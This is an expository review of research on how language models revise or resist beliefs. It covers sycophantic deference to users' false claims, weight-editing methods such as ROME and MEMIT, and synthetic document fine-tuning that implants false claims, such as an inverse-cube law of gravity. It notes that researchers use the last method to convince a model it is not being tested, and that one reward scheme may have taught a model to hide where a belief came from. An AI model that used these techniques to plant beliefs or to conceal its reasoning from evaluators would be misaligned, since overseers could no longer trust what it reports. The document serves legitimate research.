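Du and colleagues expressed false claims, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways and tested them on 18 models with up to 30 billion parameters. They tested each model only on facts it could already confirm. Commands ("Don't forget that..."), emotional appeals and references to an authority were the most persuasive, and hedges such as "might be" were the least persuasive.

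Some of this is sensible, since citing a reference work adds evidence and a hedged claim deserves less weight than a firm one. But "Just accept the goddamn truth" adds no evidence, and a model may treat "Don't forget" as an instruction to assume the claim is true.

Presenting evidence as a user's opinion can also make models underweight it. Ma and colleagues gave models the same text either as a reference note or after the words "I think". Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers with the reference note and 53.9% with "I think", while Gemma-3-4B corrected 59.8% and 44.7%. Simple deference to users would not produce this result. A model that gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion can still underweight good evidence from that user.

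### What a fair test must measure

A fair test of sycophancy has to exclude problems the model cannot solve. Otherwise, it would count ignorance as deference and make weaker models look more sycophantic than they are. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) showed models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem along with the student's claim that it was wrong. Open-weight models rejected the solution in 34.6% of cases where they had solved the problem themselves. Most models also defended solutions to textbook problems better than solutions to newly written ones. Familiarity from training might explain this, but *TrussTutor-Bench* did not test that explanation.

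The test must also reward accepting good claims. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) scores its methods on how often a model picks the answer a user suggests and on its accuracy when nobody suggests one. A model that ignored every user, including those who were right, could do well on both. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires a model both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence. However, its standard for resisting pressure is stricter than Bayes' rule because it allows an authority's bare assertion no influence.

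Studies also need to measure resistance to weak claims and acceptance of good ones at the same initial confidence. Ma et al. and Lee measure how often models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. Models are usually less confident when they are wrong, so they would change wrong answers more readily than right ones even if they gave every objection the same weight. Comparing right and wrong answers that started with equal probability would remove this effect.

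The simplest way to compare a model's responses to claims of different quality is to attach the claims to the same questions and measure the shifts in log-odds. In the pruning experiment, a false claim from a reliable source shifted Llama's log-odds by 0.90 more than the same claim from the user before pruning, and by 0.25 more afterwards. The pruned model gave way to users less often, but it was also worse at distinguishing a reliable source from an unsupported opinion.

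## Editing single facts in the weights

Researchers can also overwrite a single fact in a model's weights, then measure how hard the fact was to change and how long the replacement lasts. Most of the evidence comes from older models, mainly GPT-2 (2019), GPT-J (2021) and Llama 2 (2023).

### From a sentence to a change in the weights

Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). An edit replaces the object, for example Warsaw with Kraków.

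Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing, in 2022. It changes the weights of one feed-forward layer. At each token, such a layer takes in a list of numbers and returns another list, which the model adds to its running total. ROME treats the layer as a lookup table. The list that comes in at "Poland" is a key, and the list that comes out, which carries information about Poland, is its value. The method has four steps:

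1. Find a layer whose internal states contribute strongly to the model's factual answers.
2. Run the model on several texts that mention Poland, and average the keys to get one typical key.
3. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the layer's output at "Poland" until the model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Kraków". This output is the new value.
4. Change the layer's weights as little as possible so that the key for Poland returns the new value.

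The last step has this effect on the layer:

new output = old output + s × (new value for Poland − old value for Poland)

Here s measures how closely the incoming key matches the key for Poland. It is 1 for Poland itself, so the layer returns exactly the new value. For an unrelated subject, s should be close to 0, so the output hardly changes. A subject whose key resembles Poland's has a larger s, so the edit can change the output for that subject too.

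MEMIT, by the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to directions that barely affect existing knowledge. Researchers also edit facts with ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights.

### How researchers score an edit

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), who built the editing benchmark DocTER, list four common criteria for judging edits. *Reliability* is the share of edited questions that get the new answer, and *generalisability* is the same share for rewordings of those questions. *Locality* is whether unrelated answers, such as the capital of Peru, stay the same. *Portability* is whether related answers change when they should. The edited model in Hase and colleagues' artificial world almost always failed the portability test.

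The two most widely used datasets define success differently, as Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. On zsRE, the new answer must be more probable than any other output. If an edit from "Warsaw" to "Kraków" leaves "Kraków" at 10%, "Warsaw" at 9% and "a" at 30%, it passes CounterFact's test but fails zsRE's.

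Many of the facts in these datasets are also easy to edit. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that, before any edit, Llama 2 gave the true answer no higher probability than the false replacement for 16% of CounterFact and 43% of zsRE. Even with worked examples in the prompt, its 7-billion-parameter chat version recalled only 57% of the true answers in CounterFact. Where it didn't recall the true answer, the model may have had no settled belief for an edit to revise.

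### Popular subjects

Ma and colleagues sorted the CounterFact edits by three measures of popularity: monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the object. They call the third measure co-occurrence, but co-occurrence in LMEnt means the number of passages that mention both names, not the number of connections in a database.

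Edits were less successful for more popular facts on all three measures. Success stayed high and declined only slightly with popularity when the question used the exact wording of the edit, but it fell much further when the question was reworded. The table shows roughly how many percentage points below average the success rate was for the most popular facts.

| Measure of popularity | ROME | MEMIT |
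|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 14 | 11 |
| Links to the subject | 21 | 13 |
| Paths between subject and object | 9 | 7 |

A popular fact appears in training text in many wordings, so a model may have several ways of retrieving it, and an edit based on one sentence may not change them all. But the comparison mixes facts the model could already recall with facts it couldn't. The model was somewhat more likely to recall popular facts, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Popular facts may therefore seem more resistant partly because editing them more often means replacing an existing answer rather than supplying a missing one.

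Editing a fact often leaves some trace of the old answer in the model. Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to make 50 successful edits to Llama 2, then had GPT-4 play a user who approached each edited fact through related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer at first but later returned to the original. For example, after an edit that made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, the model recalled that Dawkins is a biologist and became confused about who had written the book.

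Edited models also often abandoned the new answer when a user doubted it. On CounterFact, after a ROME edit, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time when asked directly, but only 16.9% of the time after a user expressed doubt. This is weaker evidence that the old memory survived, because one of the two doubting prompts suggested the original answer. A model that defers to users would accept that suggestion even if the edit had erased the fact.

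### Improbable answers

Another possible predictor is how unlikely the model finds the new answer. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, define

improbability = −log P(new answer before the edit)

A new answer with a probability of 1% scores 4.6, and one with 0.01% scores 9.2. They measured failure with the same formula after the edit, so a high score there means the new answer is still improbable. The table shows the correlation between the scores before and after the edit over 2,000 CounterFact edits per model.

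| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations are positive and statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. Improbability explains about 41% of the variation in failure for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large, and less than 1% for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, the largest of the three models.

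The way these methods work could explain the weak correlations. If an editor shifted every new answer by the same amount, as a hint does in the constant-shift model, answers that started out less probable would also end up less probable. But ROME keeps adjusting the value until the model gives the new answer, so it shifts improbable answers further, and the initial probability matters less the better this adjustment works.

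Ge and colleagues also tried to predict failure from the probability of the *old* answer, and found no significant correlation. This counts against the idea that confidence makes a belief hard to revise by any method. A confident model can withstand a user's objection, but an editing algorithm can keep adjusting the weights until the answer changes. However, the finding comes from early trials for which they give no figures, and models don't know many of the CounterFact answers, which would reduce the variation in confidence and make a correlation harder to detect.

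General facts seem harder to edit than specific ones. Ge and colleagues wrote 99 pairs of false edits, each matching a specific edit, such as classing the British Shorthair cat as a dog, with a more general one, such as classing all cats as plants. All three models assigned lower probabilities to the more general edits. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports a similar pattern for MEND, which uses a small helper network to compute edits. In biology, with a training size of 1,000, MEND's accuracy was 46.2% for the most specific facts and 38.9% for the most general. This may be a case of what Sokol and colleagues call centrality, since a general fact has more consequences than a specific one. Improbability could equally explain the difference, because the more general edits in Ge and colleagues' pairs were also the less probable ones.

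### Contradiction and damage to other facts

An edit can succeed and still damage unrelated knowledge. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compared updates that added facts with updates that contradicted facts the model had learned. The researchers worked mostly with GPT-2 Small and repeated the main comparison on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They first trained each model on 2,000 facts, which they used to track damage, and then on 1,000 more.

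After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing it had learned, GPT-2 Small still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. That rose to more than 98% when the researchers updated only neurons that earlier training had rarely used. When they then trained the model on 1,000 statements contradicting the facts it had just learned, accuracy on the 2,000 unrelated facts collapsed, whichever neurons they updated. As few as 10 to 100 contradictions could bring it below 60%.

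Contradictory facts also took twice as many passes through the data to learn, and longer training could itself do more damage. But the harm also appeared in LoRA runs that used the same settings for both kinds of update. The model may also have learned a shortcut. A general tendency to give a different answer of the same type would produce much of the required change to the 1,000 memorised answers, but it would also spoil the unrelated facts. Clemente and colleagues did not test this. The contradicted facts came from a recent round of fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to beliefs from pretraining.

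Such contradictions can be detected from a model's internal state. A classifier sorted statements into known, new and contradictory with 94.7% accuracy on a pretrained GPT-2, using simple statistics of the activations and of the weight changes that training would make. A developer could use a similar test to flag risky updates before making them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on current models in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They edited three Qwen models, from versions 3.5 and 3.6, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, using LoRA rather than ROME or MEMIT. They trained on 150 question-answer pairs for each false fact, such as Lyon being the capital of France, along with 500 pairs on other topics. They then checked facts up to five links away from the edited one in a network of 432,562 facts, counting only those the model had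 answered correctly before the edit.

Facts with popular answers, meaning answers shared by many facts in the network, were the most likely to become wrong, and editing them generally did more damage elsewhere. This is compatible with the finding that facts about popular subjects are hard to edit, because Ma and colleagues measured whether an intended change held up across rewordings, while Zhang and colleagues measured unintended changes. The unintended changes may occur partly because many questions share an answer such as "France", so a shift in how the model handles that word affects all of them.

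The damage was too large for links between facts to explain all of it. In Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of the correct answers one link away became wrong, as did 74.6% of those five links away. Zhang and colleagues checked each model on 50 unrelated questions to rule out general damage. But when they trained the same model on 100 CounterFact edits at once, it also lost 89.9% of its correct answers about entities that had no part in the edits. Gemma 4 lost 76.5%. On another set of edits, Gemma lost only 9.3%, so the damage depends heavily on the set of edits used. Training the models to keep their original output on a few popular facts reduced the damage, and worked better than doing the same with random or rare facts.

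Edits can also change how a model treats evidence about facts that nobody edited. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. Before and after the edits, Anand gave the model documents contradicting 174 other facts it knew and measured the log-odds of the document's answer against the remembered one. Before editing, these log-odds varied widely between facts. After editing with MEMIT or a gently tuned LoRA, their spread shrank by more than a third, so the model distinguished less between facts to keep and facts to revise.

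The strength of the model's preference also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its error rate on the quarter of decisions where its preference was strongest rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on this. The LoRA edits made the model more stubborn and the MEMIT edits made it more credulous, but both impaired its judgement by about the same amount. The model's MMLU score did not change after the LoRA edits, so a standard test of ability would have missed the problem.

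Some editors fail more visibly when edits accumulate. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while the edits' measured success stayed at 100%. ROME's original evaluation avoids this problem by making each edit on a fresh copy of the model, according to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026). In one comparison in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), ROME's average score fell from 30.6 for single edits to 0.3 for a sequence of edits. Newer methods may work better over many edits. The editor proposed in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* still had a 99.6% success rate on Llama 3 after 2,000 consecutive edits.

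### Whether edits last

Developers often fine-tune a model for new tasks after correcting its facts. Cheng and colleagues, who first posted their results in November 2025, tested whether edits survive fine-tuning in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned mainly on common-sense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows the percentage of zsRE edits that succeeded before and after fine-tuning, for batches of 1,000 edits.

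| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning usually erased some edits, but the share erased varied too much to give a single rate. The paper's two measures of loss are also inconsistent. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J, the success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0% after LoRA fine-tuning, which would mean at least 44% of the initially successful edits failed. The paper's count of individual failures gives 25.3%.

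*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits are fragile because they come from a single wording and sit in few layers, while pretraining teaches a fact through varied text and probably spreads it over many layers. Training on many documents could therefore implant a fact more durably than an edit. Cheng and colleagues add that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations much more than editing does, and that the edits that fine-tuning erased had shifted activations less than the edits that survived.

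They also read examples and noticed that surviving edits tended to have frequent words as their targets, such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", while erased edits tended to have rarer ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. They did not count frequencies, and their published examples of erased edits also include "Poland" and "Philadelphia", which are not rare, so the pattern is best treated as a hypothesis.

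If this finding holds, it seems to conflict with the experiments on prompts, in which models were less likely to adopt a false capital when it was a frequently mentioned city. The type of fact may explain the difference. Models may resist a false claim that Beijing is a country's capital because it is already the capital of another country, but they need not resist a false claim that English is someone's mother tongue, since millions of people can share one.

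The two experiments also measure different stages. A prompt has to overcome what the model knows about the false answer. The fine-tuning experiments start with a model already edited to give that answer, then test whether it remains the most probable one as the weights change. A common word such as "English" is probable after "mother tongue" even without the edit, so it depends less on the edited weights.

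Some edited answers that appear after fine-tuning may have little to do with the edit. One edit was meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States". After unrelated fine-tuning, it answered "English". Another edit changed an engraver's place of work from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Each change is consistent with a drift towards common answers of the right type, although Cheng and colleagues attribute the first to fine-tuning removing conflicts between edits. Fine-tuning an unedited copy and checking how often it drifts to the same answers would help to separate these explanations. To test whether the type of fact matters, researchers could change some capitals to frequently mentioned cities and others to obscure ones, then compare how many edits of each kind survive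 fine-tuning.

### Confidence after an edit

Even when an edit succeeds, the model may give the new answer with little confidence. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, edited ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared the average probability the models assigned to their answers with the models' accuracy, counting the new answer as correct. After ROME edits, Llama 3.2 3B gave the new answer to 67% of reworded questions on one dataset, but its average confidence was about 52%.

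On these reworded questions, ROME moved all ten models towards underconfidence. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest this happens because an edit succeeds once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, whether or not its probability matches the model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had the opposite effect, so the two errors partly cancelled in chat models. After ROME, the base version of Llama 2 7B was 10 points underconfident, and the chat version was 3 points overconfident.

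Part of the shift toward underconfidence comes from the models' low accuracy before editing. They answered few of the original questions correctly, and the two Qwen models answered none. A model with zero accuracy can't be underconfident, so almost any successful edit would move it toward underconfidence. The researchers also multiplied token probabilities, which gives long answers lower confidence scores.

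The underconfidence seems to be limited to the edited facts. In Anand's tests, 1,000 MEMIT edits raised the model's general calibration error only from 0.296 to 0.311. But low confidence in the edited facts could help explain why users can so easily talk the model out of them. A challenge that lowers the log-odds by 2 would leave a 95% answer more likely than not, but would take an edited one from 52% to 13%. Nobody has yet tested whether the edits with the highest probability best survive doubt and fine-tuning.

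## Training a model on documents that contradict what it knows

Synthetic document fine-tuning resembles the way a model learned the original fact more closely than a single edit does. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that all treat a false claim as true, then train the target model on them. Safety researchers use the method mostly to give a model false beliefs about its situation, such as that nobody is testing it. The method also lets researchers choose how much contradicting text the model sees.

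In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly (generality), whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

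### The recipe

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. Two of the levels depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports |
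| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, they did the following:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of ideas for each type and write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
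3. Have a model criticise and revise every document once.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of each document, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. Train Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model that has already had post-training, to predict all this text, using LoRA.

Hase and colleagues pointed out that a single new fact leaves open what else should change. For example, if a model is told only that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it is unclear whether a year should still last 365 days. The first step addresses this problem because the description can answer such questions.

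The fourth step is meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The model learns to predict the topic after the tag, so it is less likely to mention it elsewhere. The trained models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

The researchers compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts meant to convince the model of the claim, then kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it links one short subject to one short object and isn't designed to implant a whole story.

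### Using the claim

One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the belief generalized, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each reply matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

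Prompting and document training both made the model apply most of the claims in such tasks, though less reliably for egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. Models trained only on English documents also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Other researchers have found it harder to get models to act on implanted claims. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe models that recalled a claim well when asked about it but did not use it during a task. Recall during tasks improved when the documents resembled the task. For a test on rewriting software, for example, they suggest documents about what regulators require when programmers rewrite software, rather than about regulators' general preferences.

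### Defending it

Prompting was much less effective than document training at making models maintain false claims when the researchers challenged them. One claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The document-trained model still replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model returned to the correct result. Document-trained models also maintained most of their claims through a four-turn debate with Claude, but abandoned some of the egregious ones.

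Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to look for contradictions before answering. It wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, but the reasoning switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it wrote that 350°F is the usual advice but still settled on 450°F. The implanted claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

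A detailed document corrected the trained models far more effectively than argument did. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, they gave up many of their false claims. But the original model was about as easily swayed when the search returned the false account. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, models followed a single document almost regardless of what they knew. An implanted belief is therefore not necessarily weaker than a genuine one just because a document can change it.

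### Representing it as true

The researchers also trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. For most claims, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false, whether the model got the claim from training documents or from a prompt. Since the prompted model often abandoned its claims under questioning, the probe's result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

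In a second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. Such a probe should be able to find any consistent difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. It detected most of the false claims, but it missed all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated shortly before it.

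Even where the probe succeeded, it may not have detected disbelief. It relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a text is. The generated documents also used words expressing surprise more often than normal web text does, which could have made them recognizable as generated.

### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could find the error. When they gave models the complete true and false accounts side by side, the models usually rejected the egregious claims. The training had added the false answer without removing the true one, and the wording of the task affected which one the model gave.

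A likely reason is that the documents leave much of the contradicting knowledge in place. Much of what a model has learned about orbits and tides conflicts with an inverse cube law of gravity, and no description could rewrite all of that physics. Little else in its knowledge depends on which golf tour Dustin Johnson joined. This matches the finding by Xu and colleagues that a model's answer holds up better under challenge when its answers to related questions agree with it.

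The number of texts that state the true fact may also matter. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some claims only have to override obscure knowledge with little support in the training data. But they did not count how often the facts appeared, and the four grades probably differ in frequency, confidence and centrality. Their results therefore can't separate these explanations.

The model might also be playing a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a fine-tuned model's beliefs are about as hard to establish as an ordinary model's. Slocum and colleagues tested for role-playing with scenarios where acting on a false claim would cause real harm. A model told to pretend that a claim was true often abandoned subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff. The document-trained model kept them more often, so pretence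 is a poor explanation for its results on those claims.

### How much text, and what kind

Models began to adopt the claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they usually gave the false answer to direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. They continued to adopt egregious claims more often as they trained on more text.

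Repeating a small set of documents also worked for the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, however, training on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones lowered belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%, even though the total amount of training was the same.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. This had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on answers to questions about consequences, which test how generally the model applies what it learned.

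The researchers started with documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the description, and still had unfilled placeholders for names. Revising them to match the description and state the claim more directly strengthened belief substantially, while making them look more realistic helped much less.

Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. Belief was about equally strong whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it on some tests. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model favoured details from newspapers over those from novels. Their training texts contained both versions of each fact, so the model could learn to favour one source over another, whereas all the documents generated by Slocum and colleagues supported the same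 version.

The researchers labelled every document with a warning that it was false and written to deceive a language model, but this weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it. Training a model to predict text raises the probability it assigns to a claim whether or not a warning comes first, so the model may never use the warning to discount the claim.

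The model did not adopt the claims when the researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true, then removed the instruction before testing. They suggest that the model had stored the claim as part of a role, separate from what it normally treats as true.

### Starting probability and final belief

The model's initial confidence predicted how strongly it believed an implanted claim after training. Before training, Slocum and colleagues had the model choose between a true and a false answer and measured the probability it gave to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after training. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor.

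This doesn't show that confident beliefs move less. As with prompts and edits, if training raised the log-odds of every claim by the same amount, the claims that started out least probable would still be the least probable afterward. Researchers would have to compare the changes in log-odds to find out whether confidence also makes the increase smaller.

### One model that believes its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a new training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They built a bank of 10,280 false claims, with several hundred documents for each. During training, each document followed a prompt containing the claim it supported, so the model could learn to treat any claim between the tags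 as true.

They then gave the model claims it had not been trained on. A reply counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tags or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in claims.

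The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made them easier. For false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000. On comparable checkpoints, the rates for the generated claims were about 54% and 76%.

The implanted beliefs were weaker when users challenged them. In one test, the user asked whether a claim was accurate, then objected twice, the second time saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model maintained the false claim to the end in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models that were each trained on documents about a single claim maintained it more often.

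Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning its source. This raised the rate under pressure to 55%, but it may partly have taught the model to hide its source, since the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of unseen claims after document training, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Much of that model's apparent belief is therefore better described as following the prompt.

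To look for hidden disbelief, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" were among the ten most strongly represented. Just after a false claim, the average count was 0.53 in the original model and 0.01 in the trained one, about the same as for a true claim.

The training also made the model less sensitive to falsehoods outside the tags. The count for false statements in an ordinary system prompt fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. A low count could therefore mean the model believes a claim, or that training has weakened its general response to false statements. Before reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which claims the model would keep when a user objected.

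### Do extreme beliefs move most?

A smaller experiment seems to contradict the idea that confidence protects a belief. A researcher trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on documents supporting one of three false claims. The first was a set of bad instructions for baking cakes, the second was that a new dwarf planet had been discovered, and the third was that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location.

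For each claim, the researcher used a truth probe to estimate the probability the models assigned to 60 other statements before and after training. Twenty were consequences that the claim should make more probable, such as updated school science lessons after the discovery of a planet. Another 20 were negations of these, and the last 20 were unrelated.

Among the related statements, those that started near 0 rose most and those that started near 1 fell most, while those that started near 0.5 moved less. The rank correlation between a statement's starting value and its change averaged −0.67 for consequences and −0.39 for negations. The researcher concluded that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

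The researcher plotted the shifts in log-odds, which could exaggerate the pattern because log-odds magnify small changes in probability near 0 and 1. A fall from 99% to 95% is a change of 1.65 in log-odds, while a fall from 50% to 46% is a change of only 0.16. Plotting probabilities would have the opposite effect, because the same change in log-odds moves an extreme belief by fewer percentage points. The scale can affect which beliefs seem to move most, but it can't explain why both extremes moved towards the middle.

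Regression towards the middle can. A statement with a very high reading may owe part of it to measurement error, so a second reading will tend to be lower even if the model hasn't changed. If the readings before and after training have the same spread and a correlation of r, the correlation between the first reading and the change is

−√((1 − r)/2)

With r = 0.7, the formula gives −0.39, the same as the figure for negations. To produce the −0.67 for consequences, r would have to be only about 0.1, so measurement error alone is a less convincing explanation there. The formula is for ordinary correlations and applies only roughly to rank correlations.

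General damage from training may also have contributed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average reading for plainly true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while the average for plainly false ones stayed below 0.05. The gap between true and false shrank by 0.10 to 0.21. Training the same model on mathematics problems, which implanted no false claim, shrank the gap by 0.13. Two sets of ordinary dialogue left it almost unchanged.

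The unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, which is hard to explain by noise or general damage unless few of them started near 0 or 1. But the movement doesn't look like sensible revision either. Documents about a new planet should make its consequences more probable, yet the average reading for those consequences fell by 0.06 in the larger model.

The three implanted claims don't show the pattern. Their log-odds rose by about 1.0 to 3.2 across the two models, and the largest rise was for a claim that started at 0.40, closer to 0.5 than any other. The probe's readings are also a doubtful measure of confidence, because before any training it scored the false claim about a dwarf planet at 0.94 in the smaller model.

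This experiment therefore doesn't refute the idea that confidence protects a belief. But there is good reason to expect less protection against training than against a prompt. When a model trains on a token to which it gave probability p, the update directly raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The increase is almost ten times larger for a token at 1% than for one at 90%, and training can repeat the update thousands of times. High confidence in the true answer may therefore mainly delay the change rather than prevent it, which would fit the finding that egregious claims need more documents.

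### Real things and invented ones

Training on documents about things that don't exist can also make a model more likely to accept other invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a method from Nutter and colleagues, asking models whether a named thing was real or fictional. Some names came from famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as a mineral called orrenite. The table shows the average probability the models gave to "real".

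| Model | Famous fiction | New inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | 0.063 | 0.343 |
| Trained to believe tagged claims | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The first kind of training did the most damage, even though each of the 25 models in that average had trained on documents about only one claim. For real people, places and things, the average stayed at about 0.95 or higher in every model, so the models had not begun to doubt familiar things. They had, however, become more willing to accept unfamiliar ones. They still recognised most famous fiction as fiction, perhaps because their original training text had often described it that way.

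The documents may encourage this, since they confidently describe researchers and institutions that don't exist. Højmark and Scheurer once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in documents they had generated.

They also saw broader damage. After training, gpt-oss-120b ended 2–10% of its replies in gibberish, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. Some of their trained models also did worse on standard tests of ability and instruction-following. This may be partly because they trained on raw documents after the model had learned to chat. In a reply to their post, another researcher describes training Nemotron 3 120B on the documents first and on chat examples afterwards. That model acted on the implanted claims and performed as well as a version trained without them.

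## Whether values and rules instilled by training resist change in the same way

Developers use further training to teach models values as well as facts. A trained-in commitment is a value, rule or honesty norm that training has made a stable tendency, such as admitting mistakes even when the user would rather not hear about them.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes normative questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from factual ones, such as what its immigration rate is. A document can show that a model has the rate wrong, but it can't show in the same way that the model is wrong to value honesty. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't determine how much a commitment should change, although facts can affect what honesty requires in a particular case.

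Texts mention Warsaw throughout pretraining, but developers instil most commitments afterwards, with far less text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on 550 billion tokens before post-training. The main stage of post-training added about 4 billion, or 0.7% as much, and most of that taught ordinary tasks.

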